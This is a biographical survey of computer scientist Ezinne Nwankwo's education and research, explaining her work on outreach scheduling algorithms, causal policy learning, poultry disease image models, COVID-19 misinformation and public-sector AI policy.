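# Ezinne Nwankwo's education, research and AI policy work

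## Education and first research, 2017 to 2022

Ezinne Nwankwo is a computer scientist who applies machine learning and causal inference to public and social services, especially homeless outreach in New York. Nwankwo did doctoral research on these problems at the University of California, Berkeley, and was a fellow at its AI Policy Hub, which trained graduate students in AI policy research. Nwankwo's early publications cover a wider range of subjects, including police cameras in New Orleans and disease in chickens in Tanzania.

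Nwankwo holds a B.A. in applied mathematics from Harvard University and an M.S. in statistical science from Duke University. According to *Ezinne Nwankwo*, an undated profile by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Harvard-Cambridge Fellowship paid for a year of research at Cambridge after the Harvard degree. At Harvard, Nwankwo had chaired assessment and evaluation for the Phillips Brooks House Association, a student public-service organisation, using statistics to judge how well its programmes worked, and had interned in data analytics for the City of Boston. Nwankwo was at Duke in 2020 and at Berkeley by 2022.

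### Prediction and causal effect

Machine learning means fitting a computer model to examples so that it gives useful answers on new cases. The answer is usually a prediction, an estimate of something unknown based on what is known, such as which disease a photograph shows or whether a person now sleeping on the street will have housing in a year. A causal effect is the difference between the outcome with an intervention and what would have happened without it. People often confuse predictions with causal effects, and in social services this can have serious consequences.

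Street outreach workers seek out people living on the streets, build relationships with them and help them towards housing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they visit 100 people every week and 20 of them have housing a year later, compared with 40 of another 100 people they never visit. A model trained to predict housing will correctly associate visits with staying on the street, but it would still be a mistake to cancel the visits. The workers may be spending their time on the hardest cases, and if only 10 of the people they visited would have found housing alone, the visits helped 10 more people into housing.

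The causal effect of an intervention on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so researchers have to estimate the missing one from similar people. They also need to know the outcome that did occur, and in outreach the evidence for that is often in a casenote, the free-text record an outreach worker writes after an interaction with a client.

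### Body cameras in New Orleans

Nwankwo's first publication was *Measuring New Orleans Police Department's Body Camera Compliance Rate* (2017), written with Thalia Orphee and Elizabeth Yemane. It measures how often officers follow the rules on body cameras.

The New Orleans Police Department had recently audited its officers' use of body-worn cameras. Looney (2016), in *Internal Audit Shows NOPD Officers Turned On Their Body Worn Cameras*, an article on the department's news site, reported that officers had switched their cameras on in nearly every encounter with citizens that year. Regan Law, a law blog relaying a Times-Picayune story, put the audit's figure at 97 to 99 per cent, up from 80 per cent when the camera programme began in May 2014. These figures are the department's own, not findings by Nwankwo, Orphee and Yemane.

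The compliance rate is the number of encounters officers filmed divided by the number they were required to film. The second number is hard to establish, because an encounter that an officer neither films nor logs is missing from both counts. This is why the rate is worth measuring from outside the department. The audit also left out how often the department released footage to the public, which critics at the time cared about at least as much as compliance.

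### "Africa's Social Contract with AI"

In 2019 Nwankwo co-wrote two articles for XRDS, the student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. *Interpreting AI and Its Place in Our Worlds*, with Christine T. Wolf, is two pages long. *Africa's Social Contract with AI*, with Belona Sonna, is longer and takes a position on whose ethics should govern AI in Africa.

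A social contract, in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, is an actual or hypothetical agreement to live under common rules. Caron and Gupta (2020) applied this idea to AI in *The Social Contract for AI*. Nwankwo and Sonna cite an earlier workshop version of that paper. For Caron and Gupta, a contract arises when society reaches enough consensus to adopt AI, which requires four conditions: a socially accepted purpose, a safe and responsible method, a socially aware level of risk and a socially beneficial outcome. Three of these conditions use the word "socially" without specifying which society. A system built in California and used in Tanzania could therefore meet all four by Californian standards but fail them by Tanzanian ones.

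Nwankwo and Sonna answer that in Africa the standards should come from social contract theories and ethical frameworks developed by African philosophers. They also warn that AI researchers who don't account for cultural differences risk perpetuating the injustices of colonial times. Among the works they cite are a 2017 paper by M. Chemhuru on finding a social contract theory in African communitarian philosophy, and an essay by the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye on traditional political ideas. In Hobbes's theory, separate individuals come first and then agree to form a society. Communitarians hold that a person becomes fully a person through relations with others, so people can owe each other duties without a contract. The difference could matter in everyday matters such as data sharing. A rule written for individuals would depend on whether each person consented, while a communitarian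 rule would presumably also cover the effects on the household or the village.

Later work has supported the warning more than the remedy. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) cites studies of data sharing and of trust in technology in Africa in which problems arose because assumptions about trust did not fit social realities. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) traces most AI ethics to Kantian and liberal thought and proposes building Afro-communitarian values into AI development. Segun argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024) that the spread of AI may endanger two values central to nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics. Much of this agreement is among scholars who start from similar premises, but the studies of trust are more independent evidence.

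Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, criticizes this remedy by examining Ubuntu, the southern African ethic most often proposed for AI. Writers usually sum it up as "a person is a person through others." Yilma finds no clear list of principles in it and argues that values such as solidarity and consensus are not unique to Africa. Developers who want to follow the maxim also have no obvious way to turn it into a design. Yilma does not accept that Ubuntu represents a continent of fifty-five countries, noting that South Africa included it in its interim constitution but left it out of the final one.

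Yilma then read the five national AI strategies that African governments had published in English, from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's reflects Ubuntu, and it does so indirectly, in a list of "key concepts" that includes people, peace and solidarity. Egypt's charter on responsible AI sets out five principles that match standard Western guidelines. Ghana's strategy recommends circulating guidelines from UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

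Only some of this criticism clearly applies to Nwankwo and Sonna. They appealed to African philosophers in general, so the complaint that Ubuntu is southern African does not affect a Ghanaian source like Gyekye. The complaint about vagueness does apply, since developers and regulators need to know what any framework requires them to do differently. The evidence from the strategies is harder to interpret. Five documents in English are a small sample, and governments can neglect a good idea. But a social contract in Caron and Gupta's sense needs actual consensus, and if African governments are not adopting African frameworks, that consensus does not yet exist, at least among officials. Yilma concludes that African institutions should now define what African AI ethics consists of, which is close to asking them to complete the work that Nwankwo and Sonna proposed.

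The XRDS essay *Africa's Social Contract with AI* is the only one of Nwankwo's six publications from 2017 to 2022 about how Africa should govern AI. Three others, a paper on COVID-19 misinformation, a dataset of poultry images and a study of models trained on such images, are applied research on African problems. The remaining two, the New Orleans study and the piece with Wolf, address neither topic. Her publications from this period do not support describing her as a specialist in African AI policy, though the essay alone might suggest it.

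### COVID-19 misinformation

The distrust left by colonial rule comes up again in *Topic Modeling Approaches for Understanding COVID-19 Misinformation Spread in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which Nwankwo, Okolo and Habonimana wrote in 2020 for a Harvard workshop on AI for social good. They asked how AI methods could help health officials see which false stories were circulating. The paper is a proposal, and they did not train a model for it.

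They began by reading a small sample of tweets and messages already known to be false. One WhatsApp message described COVID-19 as a biological weapon. The themes that stood out to them were distrust of philanthropic organisations, of developed nations and of leaders at home. They suggested that the distrust went back to colonial times, but said that only a more formal study could settle it.

Their proposed next step was topic modelling, which sorts a large pile of texts by subject without anyone reading them all. They considered two tools. Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, so that

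P(word | document) = Σₖ P(word | topic k) × P(topic k | document).

The algorithm uses only the words to infer the topics that would best account for them. If "vaccine", "injection" and "sterile" often appear in the same messages, they get high probabilities in the same topic. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. It doesn't produce topics on its own, so a researcher has to add a step that groups texts with similar numbers. Officials could then respond to people's worries. For example, if many messages about a vaccine were negative, a government could address that fear in its announcements.

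The difficulty is collecting the right data, because a topic model can find messages about vaccines but cannot separate the false ones from the true ones. Earlier researchers had studied searches about HIV or tweets about Ebola, which they could collect by keyword. Nwankwo and colleagues needed only the false messages, many of them on WhatsApp, where encryption hides the content from outsiders. They suggested asking the public to send in false messages and had contacted an organisation that already collected them. That seems practical, but the sample would lean towards rumours that somebody had already found suspicious and would tend to miss those that nobody doubts, which may be the most dangerous.

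*Fact-checking the Covid-19 Infodemic in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) offers a partial check on the three themes. It analysed hundreds of hoaxes from 2020 in a fact-checkers' database and found that false "cures" and politics were major themes. Politics fits the 2020 reading reasonably well, but cures are missing from it, perhaps because Nwankwo and colleagues were looking for the attitudes behind the messages rather than their subjects. The general method is still in use. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) presents a topic-modelling framework for COVID-19 and monkeypox misinformation on Twitter.

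### Diagnosing poultry disease from photographs

Nwankwo and Sonna's essay cited a 2018 talk by Dina Machuve, a Tanzanian computer scientist, about a poultry app and East African farmers' trust in AI. Nwankwo later worked with Machuve on diagnosing poultry diseases. In 2021, they and three other colleagues released a set of laboratory-labelled images. *Poultry diseases diagnostics models using deep learning* (Machuve, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2022) describes the models that followed. It has far more data than any of Nwankwo's other early publications. Machuve oversaw the collection and labelling in Tanzania, and Machuve and Nwankwo annotated the images, trained the models and led the writing.

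The question was whether a phone could recognise three common diseases from a picture of a chicken's droppings: coccidiosis (caused by a parasite), salmonella (a bacterium) and Newcastle disease (a virus). About 4.6 million Tanzanian households keep chickens. Laboratory diagnosis takes three or four days and costs more than most farmers can afford. Farmers usually get advice from agricultural extension officers, each of whom serves 10,000 to 20,000 farmers.

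Between February 2020 and February 2021, the team used ordinary smartphones to photograph droppings on farms in the Arusha and Kilimanjaro regions. They labelled 1,255 images using PCR tests, which copy a stretch of genetic material unique to a pathogen until there is enough to detect. A vet or field officer labelled the other 6,812 by eye. Coccidiosis droppings were mostly dark brown and flat, Newcastle droppings were green, salmonella droppings were white and loose, and healthy droppings were grey and white and solid.

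Machuve and colleagues first trained a small convolutional neural network from scratch. This kind of network passes filters over an image, detecting fine detail in its early layers and more general features in later ones. They then tried four larger networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs. They kept what each network had learned but replaced its final layers with a new classifier for the four classes, three diseases and healthy. They then fine-tuned the networks by retraining some of the older layers with very small adjustments. They got the best results when they also froze the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, so that training on the small new dataset could not disrupt them.

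| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning, normalisation frozen | F1 score, Newcastle disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network from scratch | 83.06% | not applicable | 0.14 |
| VGG16 | 85.85% | 95.01% | 0.77 |
| InceptionV3 | 94.79% | 95.45% | 0.77 |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.46% | 98.02% | 0.94 |
| Xception | 88.27% | 98.24% | 0.98 |

The F1 score in the last column combines precision (how many of the model's Newcastle diagnoses are right) with recall (how many of the true Newcastle cases it finds), as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The small network was right 83 per cent of the time overall but was close to useless on Newcastle disease. Its overall accuracy hid this because only 376 of the 6,812 farm-labelled images, about 5.5 per cent, showed that disease. InceptionV3 never raised a false alarm for Newcastle but found only 62.7 per cent of the cases.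 For a farmer, a missed case is worse than a false alarm because the virus is contagious.

Xception was the most accurate model, but Machuve and colleagues recommended MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 takes up 26 megabytes, compared with Xception's 238, showed less sign of overfitting (learning quirks of the training images that don't apply to new ones) and could run on a phone without an internet connection. For a farm tool, these advantages seem worth losing 0.22 percentage points of accuracy.

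The 98 per cent figure measures only how well the model agrees with experts judging by eye, because the test set held only farm-labelled images. Machuve and colleagues say those experts could easily confuse salmonella with healthy droppings. They expected the model to work elsewhere in Tanzania, but they had trained and tested it on images from two northern regions, and field trials were still to come. *Toward smart health monitoring*, a 2026 review, describes newer systems that use written case records and structured veterinary knowledge as well as images.

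All of these scores measure prediction. Finding out whether the app causes farmers to lose fewer birds would require comparing farmers who have it with similar farmers who do not.

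## Doctoral study at Berkeley and methods for allocating scarce services, to 2024

Nwankwo's doctoral work at Berkeley is about how to decide who should get help when there isn't enough for everyone. Boston University's *Rising Stars New England 2024 Scholars* describes her as a fourth-year PhD student, which suggests she entered the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences in about 2021. She passed her qualifying exam and became a PhD candidate in September 2025.

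Michael I. Jordan and Amanda Coston advised Nwankwo. Jordan works in machine learning and statistics, and helped invent latent Dirichlet allocation, the topic model Nwankwo had considered for COVID-19 rumours in 2020. Coston, a statistician, studies data problems that threaten the validity, reliability and fairness of algorithmic decision tools, according to *Amanda Coston*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences. Nwankwo has also written regularly with Angela Zhou and Lauri Goldkind. Zhou, an assistant professor at the University of Southern California and a former postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, works on data-driven decisions under uncertainty. Goldkind is at Fordham University in New York.

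In November 2024, Nwankwo reported that Boston University had named her a New England Rising Star in Data Science. The university chose ten doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from underrepresented racial and ethnic backgrounds, preferring those who worked on public-interest technology. They received mentoring and preparation for the academic job market.

### Scheduling outreach visits and calls to farmers

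Breaking Ground provides permanent and transitional housing in New York City and sends outreach workers onto the streets day and night. It holds that people can manage psychiatric and other problems better once they have a permanent home. It has too few outreach workers to see everyone, and they may not find the clients they look for.

Leket, Israel's national food bank, harvests and collects farm produce that might otherwise rot, and distributes food to 175,000 people a week. Its staff phone farmers to ask whether they have produce to spare, but farmers may be in the fields or too busy to answer.

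*A Resource-Constrained Stochastic Scheduling Algorithm for Homeless Street Outreach* (Artman, Mate et al., 2024) treated these as one mathematical problem. Its thirteen authors included researchers at IBM and staff from both organisations. Conor Artman was the first author, and the paper credits Aditya Mate and Nwankwo with equal contributions.

The problem is a "restless bandit". In the basic bandit problem, a gambler must decide which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play without knowing their odds, and a machine stays as it was until someone plays it. The problem here is called restless because homeless clients move into shelters or return to the street whether or not anyone visits them. Each client (or farm) is an "arm", and the organisation can reach only M of its N arms in each period.

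Artman and colleagues put every Breaking Ground client in one of four states: on the street, in stabilisation housing such as a shelter, in transitional housing, or in permanent housing. They gave each farm two states, with or without produce available. They assumed that the next state of each client or farm, called an arm, depends only on its current state and on whether anyone contacts it. A table of probabilities, the transition matrix P, describes how an arm moves between states.

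#### Estimating changes that nobody sees

Workers learn a client's state only when they find the client, so the records have gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers and just two states, that someone on the street has a 10 per cent chance of moving into housing each month, and someone in housing has an 80 per cent chance of staying there. The chance that a person on the street now has housing in two months is

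0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

The first term covers people who move into housing in the second month, and the second covers people who move in during the first month and stay housed. The calculation also works in reverse. If about 17 per cent of people seen on the street have housing when a worker next sees them two months later, that is evidence about the monthly probabilities, even though nobody saw them in between.

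For a gap of k steps, the probability of going from state i to state j is the entry (Pᵏ)ᵢⱼ, found by multiplying the matrix by itself. Artman and colleagues look for the matrix that best explains all the recorded gaps, using the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σ Mᵢⱼₖ log[f(k | i) × (Pᵏ)ᵢⱼ].

Mᵢⱼₖ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j over k steps, and f(k | i) is the probability of a k-step gap after state i.

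The algorithm updates its estimates as new observations come in, using a form of Thompson sampling. Standard Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for the unknown probabilities, draws one set at random, acts as if it were true and then updates the range. The random draws lead it to try options it has little data on. Artman and colleagues approximated the range with Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of candidate values, called particles, towards values that fit the data well. Their experiments used a single particle, which is fast and limits experimentation on vulnerable people. But one particle cannot represent a range, so in practice the method acts on something close to a single best guess.

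#### Picking whom to visit

Suppose there are three clients on the street and time for one visit this month. The numbers are again invented.

| Client | Chance of housing without a visit | Chance with a visit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| B | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| C | 2% | 7% | 5 points |

Visiting B gives an expected 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.82 people in housing. Visiting either A, who has the best prospects, or C, who has the worst, gives only 0.67.

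Suppose that anyone who finds housing keeps it. By the following month, there is a 50 per cent chance that A no longer needs the visit, so the expected gain from visiting A falls to 2.5 points. C is probably still on the street, and the expected gain from visiting C is 4.9 points. The two gains started out equal, but C's is now almost twice A's, although nobody has seen either of them. B still has the highest expected gain, at 14 points, unless the worker learned that B had moved into housing, in which case C should get the next visit.

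Real schedules have to account for later months, and with many clients there are far too many combinations of states to search. Artman and colleagues used a common shortcut, the Whittle index. It supposes that the organisation receives a subsidy for each client it leaves alone. A client's index is the subsidy at which visiting and not visiting are equally good. If only one month matters, the index is the gain in the table; otherwise it also includes effects on later months. The organisation calculates each client's index separately and visits the M clients with the highest indices.

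This requires clients to be independent of one another. Artman and colleagues call that assumption mild, arguing that homeless clients do not influence each other. It seems less mild for housing, because when one client takes the last free apartment, the next has to wait.

#### What the simulations measured

The Breaking Ground data covered 5,904 clients from October 2007 to June 2021, with 776,233 casenotes. The Leket data covered 2,556 farmers from March 2010 to May 2021. Artman and colleagues used these records to estimate transition probabilities for simulations. They compared their algorithm with random choice and with a "myopic" rule that considers only the next step. For groups of 10, 50 and 100 arms, their algorithm earned the most reward on both datasets, followed by the myopic rule and random choice, in that order.

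In the simulations, contacting an arm earned a reward equal to the square of its state number and sent it back to state 1, while leaving it alone earned nothing. This fits Leket fairly well, because a call to a farm with produce earns 4 points, a call to one without earns 1, and collecting the produce empties the farm. For Breaking Ground, the reset stands for a client moving to the next stage of a housing application and starting to wait again. But the simulation fixed the effect of a visit in advance, and the algorithm had to learn only how clients change when nobody visits. The results therefore don't show whether visits help people into housing, or how much. Nwankwo's later casenote studies with Breaking Ground address that question.

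Artman and colleagues quantified the gain only for Leket. They fitted the algorithm to the first half of the data, ran it in simulation over a period as long as the second half, and compared its average reward with the rewards in Leket's records. The algorithm averaged about 3 points, "roughly triple" Leket's average of about 1. Where the records didn't show a farm's state, the researchers credited Leket with the highest possible reward, which should have favoured Leket.

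This comparison still makes the algorithm look better than it is. By the paper's calculation, choosing farms at random in the simulation would earn an average of 2.5 points, halfway between 1 and 4. Random choice would therefore produce most of the apparent gain over Leket, presumably because the simulated farms differ from the real ones or because the two averages count different things. A fairer comparison is between the algorithm's 3 points and the 2.5 from random choice, an improvement of about 20 per cent.

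Artman and colleagues wanted to test the algorithm against human schedulers on some of the real farms or clients, but could not for practical reasons. They report no deployment at either organisation. They call the work "prospective", meaning that they planned from the start to build one tool for several organisations, because most data science projects for charities end as one-off prototypes that nobody maintains. Their evidence for this approach is mixed, because they had picked Breaking Ground and Leket expecting both to have scheduling problems, and they could not fit a third partner, Change Machine, into the same formulation.

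### Choosing who gets help when outcomes are noisy

The scheduling algorithm needs a single score for each outcome, but an anti-poverty programme may record many imprecise measurements for each household, including wages, savings and food consumption. *Reduced-Rank Outcome Compression for Causal Policy Optimization* (Nwankwo, Jordan and Zhou, 2026) addresses this problem. A preprint appeared in 2024 under a different title, and Zhou announced in May 2026 that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* had accepted the paper with minor revisions.

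A policy, in this kind of work, is a rule that decides who receives which intervention. Let X be a household's characteristics, Y(t) its list of outcomes under intervention t, and ρ the weights a decision-maker puts on those outcomes. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[Σₜ π(t | X) × ρᵀY(t)],

the average weighted outcome if the policy decided who got what. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value. In the preprint, Nwankwo, Jordan and Zhou do this in three steps.

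**Compressing the outcomes.** An ordinary regression predicts each outcome separately from the household's characteristics. Reduced-rank regression assumes that a few hidden factors, such as general financial security, lie behind all of them:

Y(t) ≈ Aₜ Bₜ X.

The matrix Bₜ turns the characteristics into factors, and Aₜ turns the factors into a prediction for every outcome. With 36 characteristics and seven outcomes, ordinary regression estimates 36 × 7 = 252 coefficients for each intervention. With two factors, the matrices have 36 × 2 + 2 × 7 = 86 entries. Estimating fewer numbers makes the model less likely to fit random errors.

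To remove noise, the model's predictions then replace the recorded outcomes. Suppose a household scores 1.5 on a single factor, which counts double for wages and once for savings, so the model predicts 3 for wages and 1.5 for savings. If the survey recorded 5 and 0.5, perhaps because it was taken in an unusually good month for wages, using the predictions instead lowers the equally weighted total from 5.5 to 4.5. But some of what looks like noise may be real. If the programme raises wages in a way that the factors don't capture, the method will remove that effect too.

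**Estimating and improving the policy.** As with any causal effect, one of each household's two outcomes is missing. One solution, the direct method, uses the model's predictions for both. Another is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity eₜ(X) is the probability that a household with characteristics X receives intervention t. The method averages

π(t | X) × 1[T = t] ÷ eₜ(X) × ρᵀY,

where 1[T = t] is 1 if the household actually received t and 0 if it did not. A household that had a 25 per cent chance of its intervention counts four times, standing in for three similar households that received something else. The estimate is right on average if the propensities are right, but a few heavily weighted households can swing it a long way. Using the denoised outcomes in place of Y makes these swings smaller.

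Nwankwo, Jordan and Zhou also add a control variate, a term that averages zero but tends to cancel some of the remaining error. It is based on 1 − 1[T = t] ÷ eₜ(X). When the propensity, eₜ(X), is one half, this equals −1 for households that received t and +1 for the others, so the values average zero. The researchers then use a computer to adjust the policy in small steps that raise its estimated value, and check the result on households not used in that process.

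In simulations with eight characteristics, five outcomes and two true factors, denoising made every kind of estimate less variable and helped most in small samples. The test was favourable because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes.

#### The cash-transfer case study

Their real data came from a randomised trial in Niger, Senegal, Mauritania and Burkina Faso. Every household was part of a regular cash-transfer programme. They compared households that got nothing more with households that also got a package of six measures, including coaching, savings groups, business training and a one-off cash grant. They used 3,311 of the 4,139 households to find policies and the other 828 to test them. The seven outcomes were wages, food consumption, business health, business revenue, business assets, investments and savings.

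When they evaluated one fixed policy on the test households, denoising with the reduced-rank version cut the variance of the estimates from 111.7 under standard propensity weighting to 5.0. Most of that improvement did not require hidden factors, since predictions from ordinary regression brought the variance down to 8.4. With control variates added, ordinary regression had a lower variance than the reduced-rank version, at 2.8 compared with 5.1. Low variance does not rule out bias, which they could not measure in real data.

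They then used each method to search for the best policy. The table shows the value of each resulting policy on the test households, estimated by standard propensity weighting, with its standard deviation. Higher values are better.

| Method used to find the policy | Value with two factors | Value with three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting, recorded outcomes | −0.224 ± 10.120 | −0.224 ± 10.120 |
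| Direct method, ordinary regression | 0.180 ± 11.959 | 0.180 ± 11.959 |
| Direct method, reduced-rank regression | 0.144 ± 11.461 | 0.363 ± 12.557 |
| Propensity weighting, reduced-rank outcomes | 0.046 ± 11.217 | 0.321 ± 12.348 |

The first two rows do not use factors, so their values stay the same. Denoised outcomes beat recorded outcomes in both columns, which is the paper's main claim. Reduced-rank regression beat ordinary regression with three factors but lost with two, five and six.

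The standard deviations are much larger than any of these differences. If they describe variation among the 828 test households, as they appear to, each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which is larger than the gap between −0.224 and 0.046. The case study is decent evidence that denoising makes the estimates more stable, but weak evidence that it leads to better choices about who gets help.

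The policies relied most on the household head's sex, age, years of education and difficulty lifting a 10-kilogram bag. An agency might have good reasons to favour people on some of these grounds, but selecting them by sex or physical ability could also be discriminatory. Nwankwo, Jordan and Zhou call for discussion with experts in the field about non-discriminatory policies and possible fairness constraints. All of their evidence comes from simulations and past trial data, and they report no programme that has used the method to choose recipients.

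## The AI Policy Hub fellowship and work on public-sector AI, 2023 to 2026

Alongside the technical papers, Nwankwo joined several group projects on how governments and public services should use AI. The largest had 35 authors, so any one passage in these publications does not necessarily express Nwankwo's own opinion.

### A white paper for the Congressional Black Caucus

In February 2024 the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of the US Congress, launched a series of discussions on AI and discrimination (Nextgov, *Congressional Black Caucus launches AI Policy Series spotlighting discrimination*, 2024). A white paper written for the caucus, *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* (Djanegara, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is also dated February 2024, although Nwankwo's publication list puts it in 2023. Nwankwo wrote it with nine co-authors, including researchers at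 Stanford University and the head of Black in AI, an organisation that works to broaden representation in the field. They call it an educational document and leave most decisions about regulation to policymakers.

The paper covers generative AI, healthcare and education, and finds possible gains and harms in each. In one study it cites, AI tools improved the performance of customer support agents by 14 per cent on average and by more than 30 per cent for the least experienced. Such tools could help people who have had fewer chances to gain experience. But Black Americans are more likely to work in jobs that are easy to automate, such as truck driving and office work. In schools, a model that predicts which students will drop out could get them help early, or it could lead teachers to give up on them.

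The example most relevant to public services is a tool that health insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were no sicker, even though race was not one of its inputs. The tool predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. If the tool had used the frequency and severity of chronic illness instead, it would have flagged more than twice as many Black patients. Djanegara and colleagues say this shows a need for regulation to keep cost-cutting from overriding patients' needs.

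They say much less about housing and welfare. They write that AI has worsened racial bias in housing and "a variety of public services", but their example is a mortgage-lending system that charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher rates. Their general position, close to that of "Africa's Social Contract with AI", is that technology carries the values of the people who build it. They add that AI should assist human judgment and never replace it.

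### The AI Policy Hub

Two University of California research groups, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the CITRIS Policy Lab, launched the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley in March 2022. It trained graduate students from different disciplines to do research that policymakers could use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, helped fund it. The institute's grant page, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), lists a recommended grant of $600,000. The Hub had 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers across three cohorts, according to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*.

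Nwankwo was one of six fellows in the 2024–25 cohort, announced in CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows*. Nwankwo's project was about using data-driven tools responsibly in social services. The other fellows worked on privacy, proving where AI systems come from, collecting reports of AI incidents, AI in legal proceedings, and involving the public in AI development.

The fellows presented their research at a symposium in Berkeley on 22 April 2025. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* (2025) describes Nwankwo's talk in one line as guidance on the responsible use of these tools and lists no recommendations. Nwankwo's broader stated aim is to build AI that still works in "imperfect real-world environments" and to help public bodies use it well.

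### Why the person at highest risk may not benefit most

The healthcare tool predicted the wrong thing, cost instead of illness. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that even a tool that predicts the right thing perfectly can send help to the wrong people. Their working paper is about automated decision systems, which use patterns in past data to inform decisions about individuals. It grew out of a five-day workshop at the Banff International Research Station in Canada, and Nwankwo, Coston and Zhou were among its 35 authors.

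Suppose an agency has 100 places in a programme that helps people stay housed. Three groups of 100 people each could use those places, and a risk score correctly predicts how many in each group would return to homelessness without help.

| Group | Return to homelessness without the programme | Return with the programme | Returns prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 90% | 85% | 5 |
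| Middle risk | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Lowest risk | 30% | 20% | 10 |

If the agency follows the score, it gives every place to the highest-risk group and prevents 5 returns. Giving the places to the middle group would prevent 30, and even the lowest-risk group would benefit more than the highest. Perhaps the people at highest risk need more intensive support than this programme offers. The score is accurate, but it estimates only the first column of percentages, and the agency needs the difference between the two columns.

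Let Y be 1 if a person returns to homelessness and 0 if not, and let X be what the agency knows about that person. The two ways of choosing are then:

- **Targeting on risk:** help people for whom E[Y(0) | X] is above some threshold.
- **Targeting on benefit:** help people for whom E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] is above some threshold.

The second quantity is the causal effect for people with characteristics X, written here so that a positive number means fewer returns.

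Liu and colleagues find that many systems in practice don't even estimate the first quantity, because they learn from all past records together, including those of people who received help. Suppose the agency had given the programme to everyone in the middle group and nobody else. Its records would show that 30 per cent of the middle group returned to homelessness, the same as in the lowest-risk group. A model trained on those records would rate the two groups as equally safe. If the agency then withdrew the programme from the middle group, that group's rate would double to 60 per cent.

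Agencies also use one score to guide different interventions. Some US courts use predictions of whether a defendant will miss a court date to decide both whom to detain and whom to place on supervised release. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Monitoring can make outcomes worse by catching more people in technical violations of their conditions, so a defendant who would be helped in Queens could be harmed in Cook County with the same risk score.

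#### The case for targeting on risk

An agency may still have good reasons to help the people at highest risk. Liu and colleagues accept that giving priority to the neediest fits common ideas of fairness, and they ask agencies to make that choice openly. In the example, choosing the highest-risk group results in 25 returns to homelessness that could have been prevented. Some people would accept that result, particularly if the programme also kept its clients safer in ways that the table leaves out. There is no conflict if the people at highest risk also gain the most, and Liu and colleagues say that agencies should investigate how often the two groups differ in real services.

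Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk. A randomised trial would need about 680 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 5-point gain in the highest-risk group, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 40 in each arm would be enough for the 30-point gain in the middle group.

Without a trial, researchers have to rely on past records and on several assumptions:

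- **Overlap:** some people of each kind received the service and some did not. The agency that helped everyone in the middle group has no record of what happens to such people without help.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the records include everything that affected both who got help and how they fared. This fails if a caseworker acted on an impression that never reached the file.
- **No interference:** helping one person does not change another's outcome. Competition for apartments can break this assumption, as in the scheduling study.

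Liu and colleagues acknowledge that automated decision systems often violate these assumptions, and they call for sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong.

#### What designers and evaluators should do

Liu and colleagues want designers to work out how a prediction will affect a decision, and how that decision will affect people, before choosing what to predict. Sometimes a plain risk score will be enough. In other cases designers could build two models, one predicting outcomes with the service and the other without it, or estimate the service's benefit directly.

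Evaluators should measure how decisions and outcomes change after an agency adopts a tool, not only test its accuracy on old data. They should compare the tool with what the agency would otherwise do, such as applying fixed priority categories or leaving the choice to caseworkers. They should also count the full cost of running the tool, since the money might do more good if spent on more places.

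Many American cities, for example, adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide who should get scarce housing, in response to a federal requirement to standardise their assessments and put the most vulnerable people first. The consultancy OrgCode developed it in 2013, and cities could download it for free. But each assessment was an hour-long conversation about sensitive subjects, and cities received no extra resources to carry them out. Later evaluations found that the scores could miss how vulnerable some people were and that some groups had worse outcomes. OrgCode then said that cities should phase it out. Scoring vulnerability more accurately would have fixed only part of the problem, because the questionnaire did not estimate how much housing would help each person.

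Estimating benefit with causal methods isn't enough to improve services either. In an earlier pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes according to their estimated effect on each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for studying how staff use a tool as well as what it calculates.

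### Buying AI for local government

Many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own tools, so they buy them from vendors. Liu and colleagues warn that a vendor's accuracy figures usually come from a different population or setting, and may be a poor guide to how well the tool will work for the buyer. In November 2025, Nwankwo co-organised the "Principles and Metrics Makerspace on AI Procurement" at EAAMO, an academic conference on algorithms and access to opportunity, which the University of Pittsburgh hosted that year.

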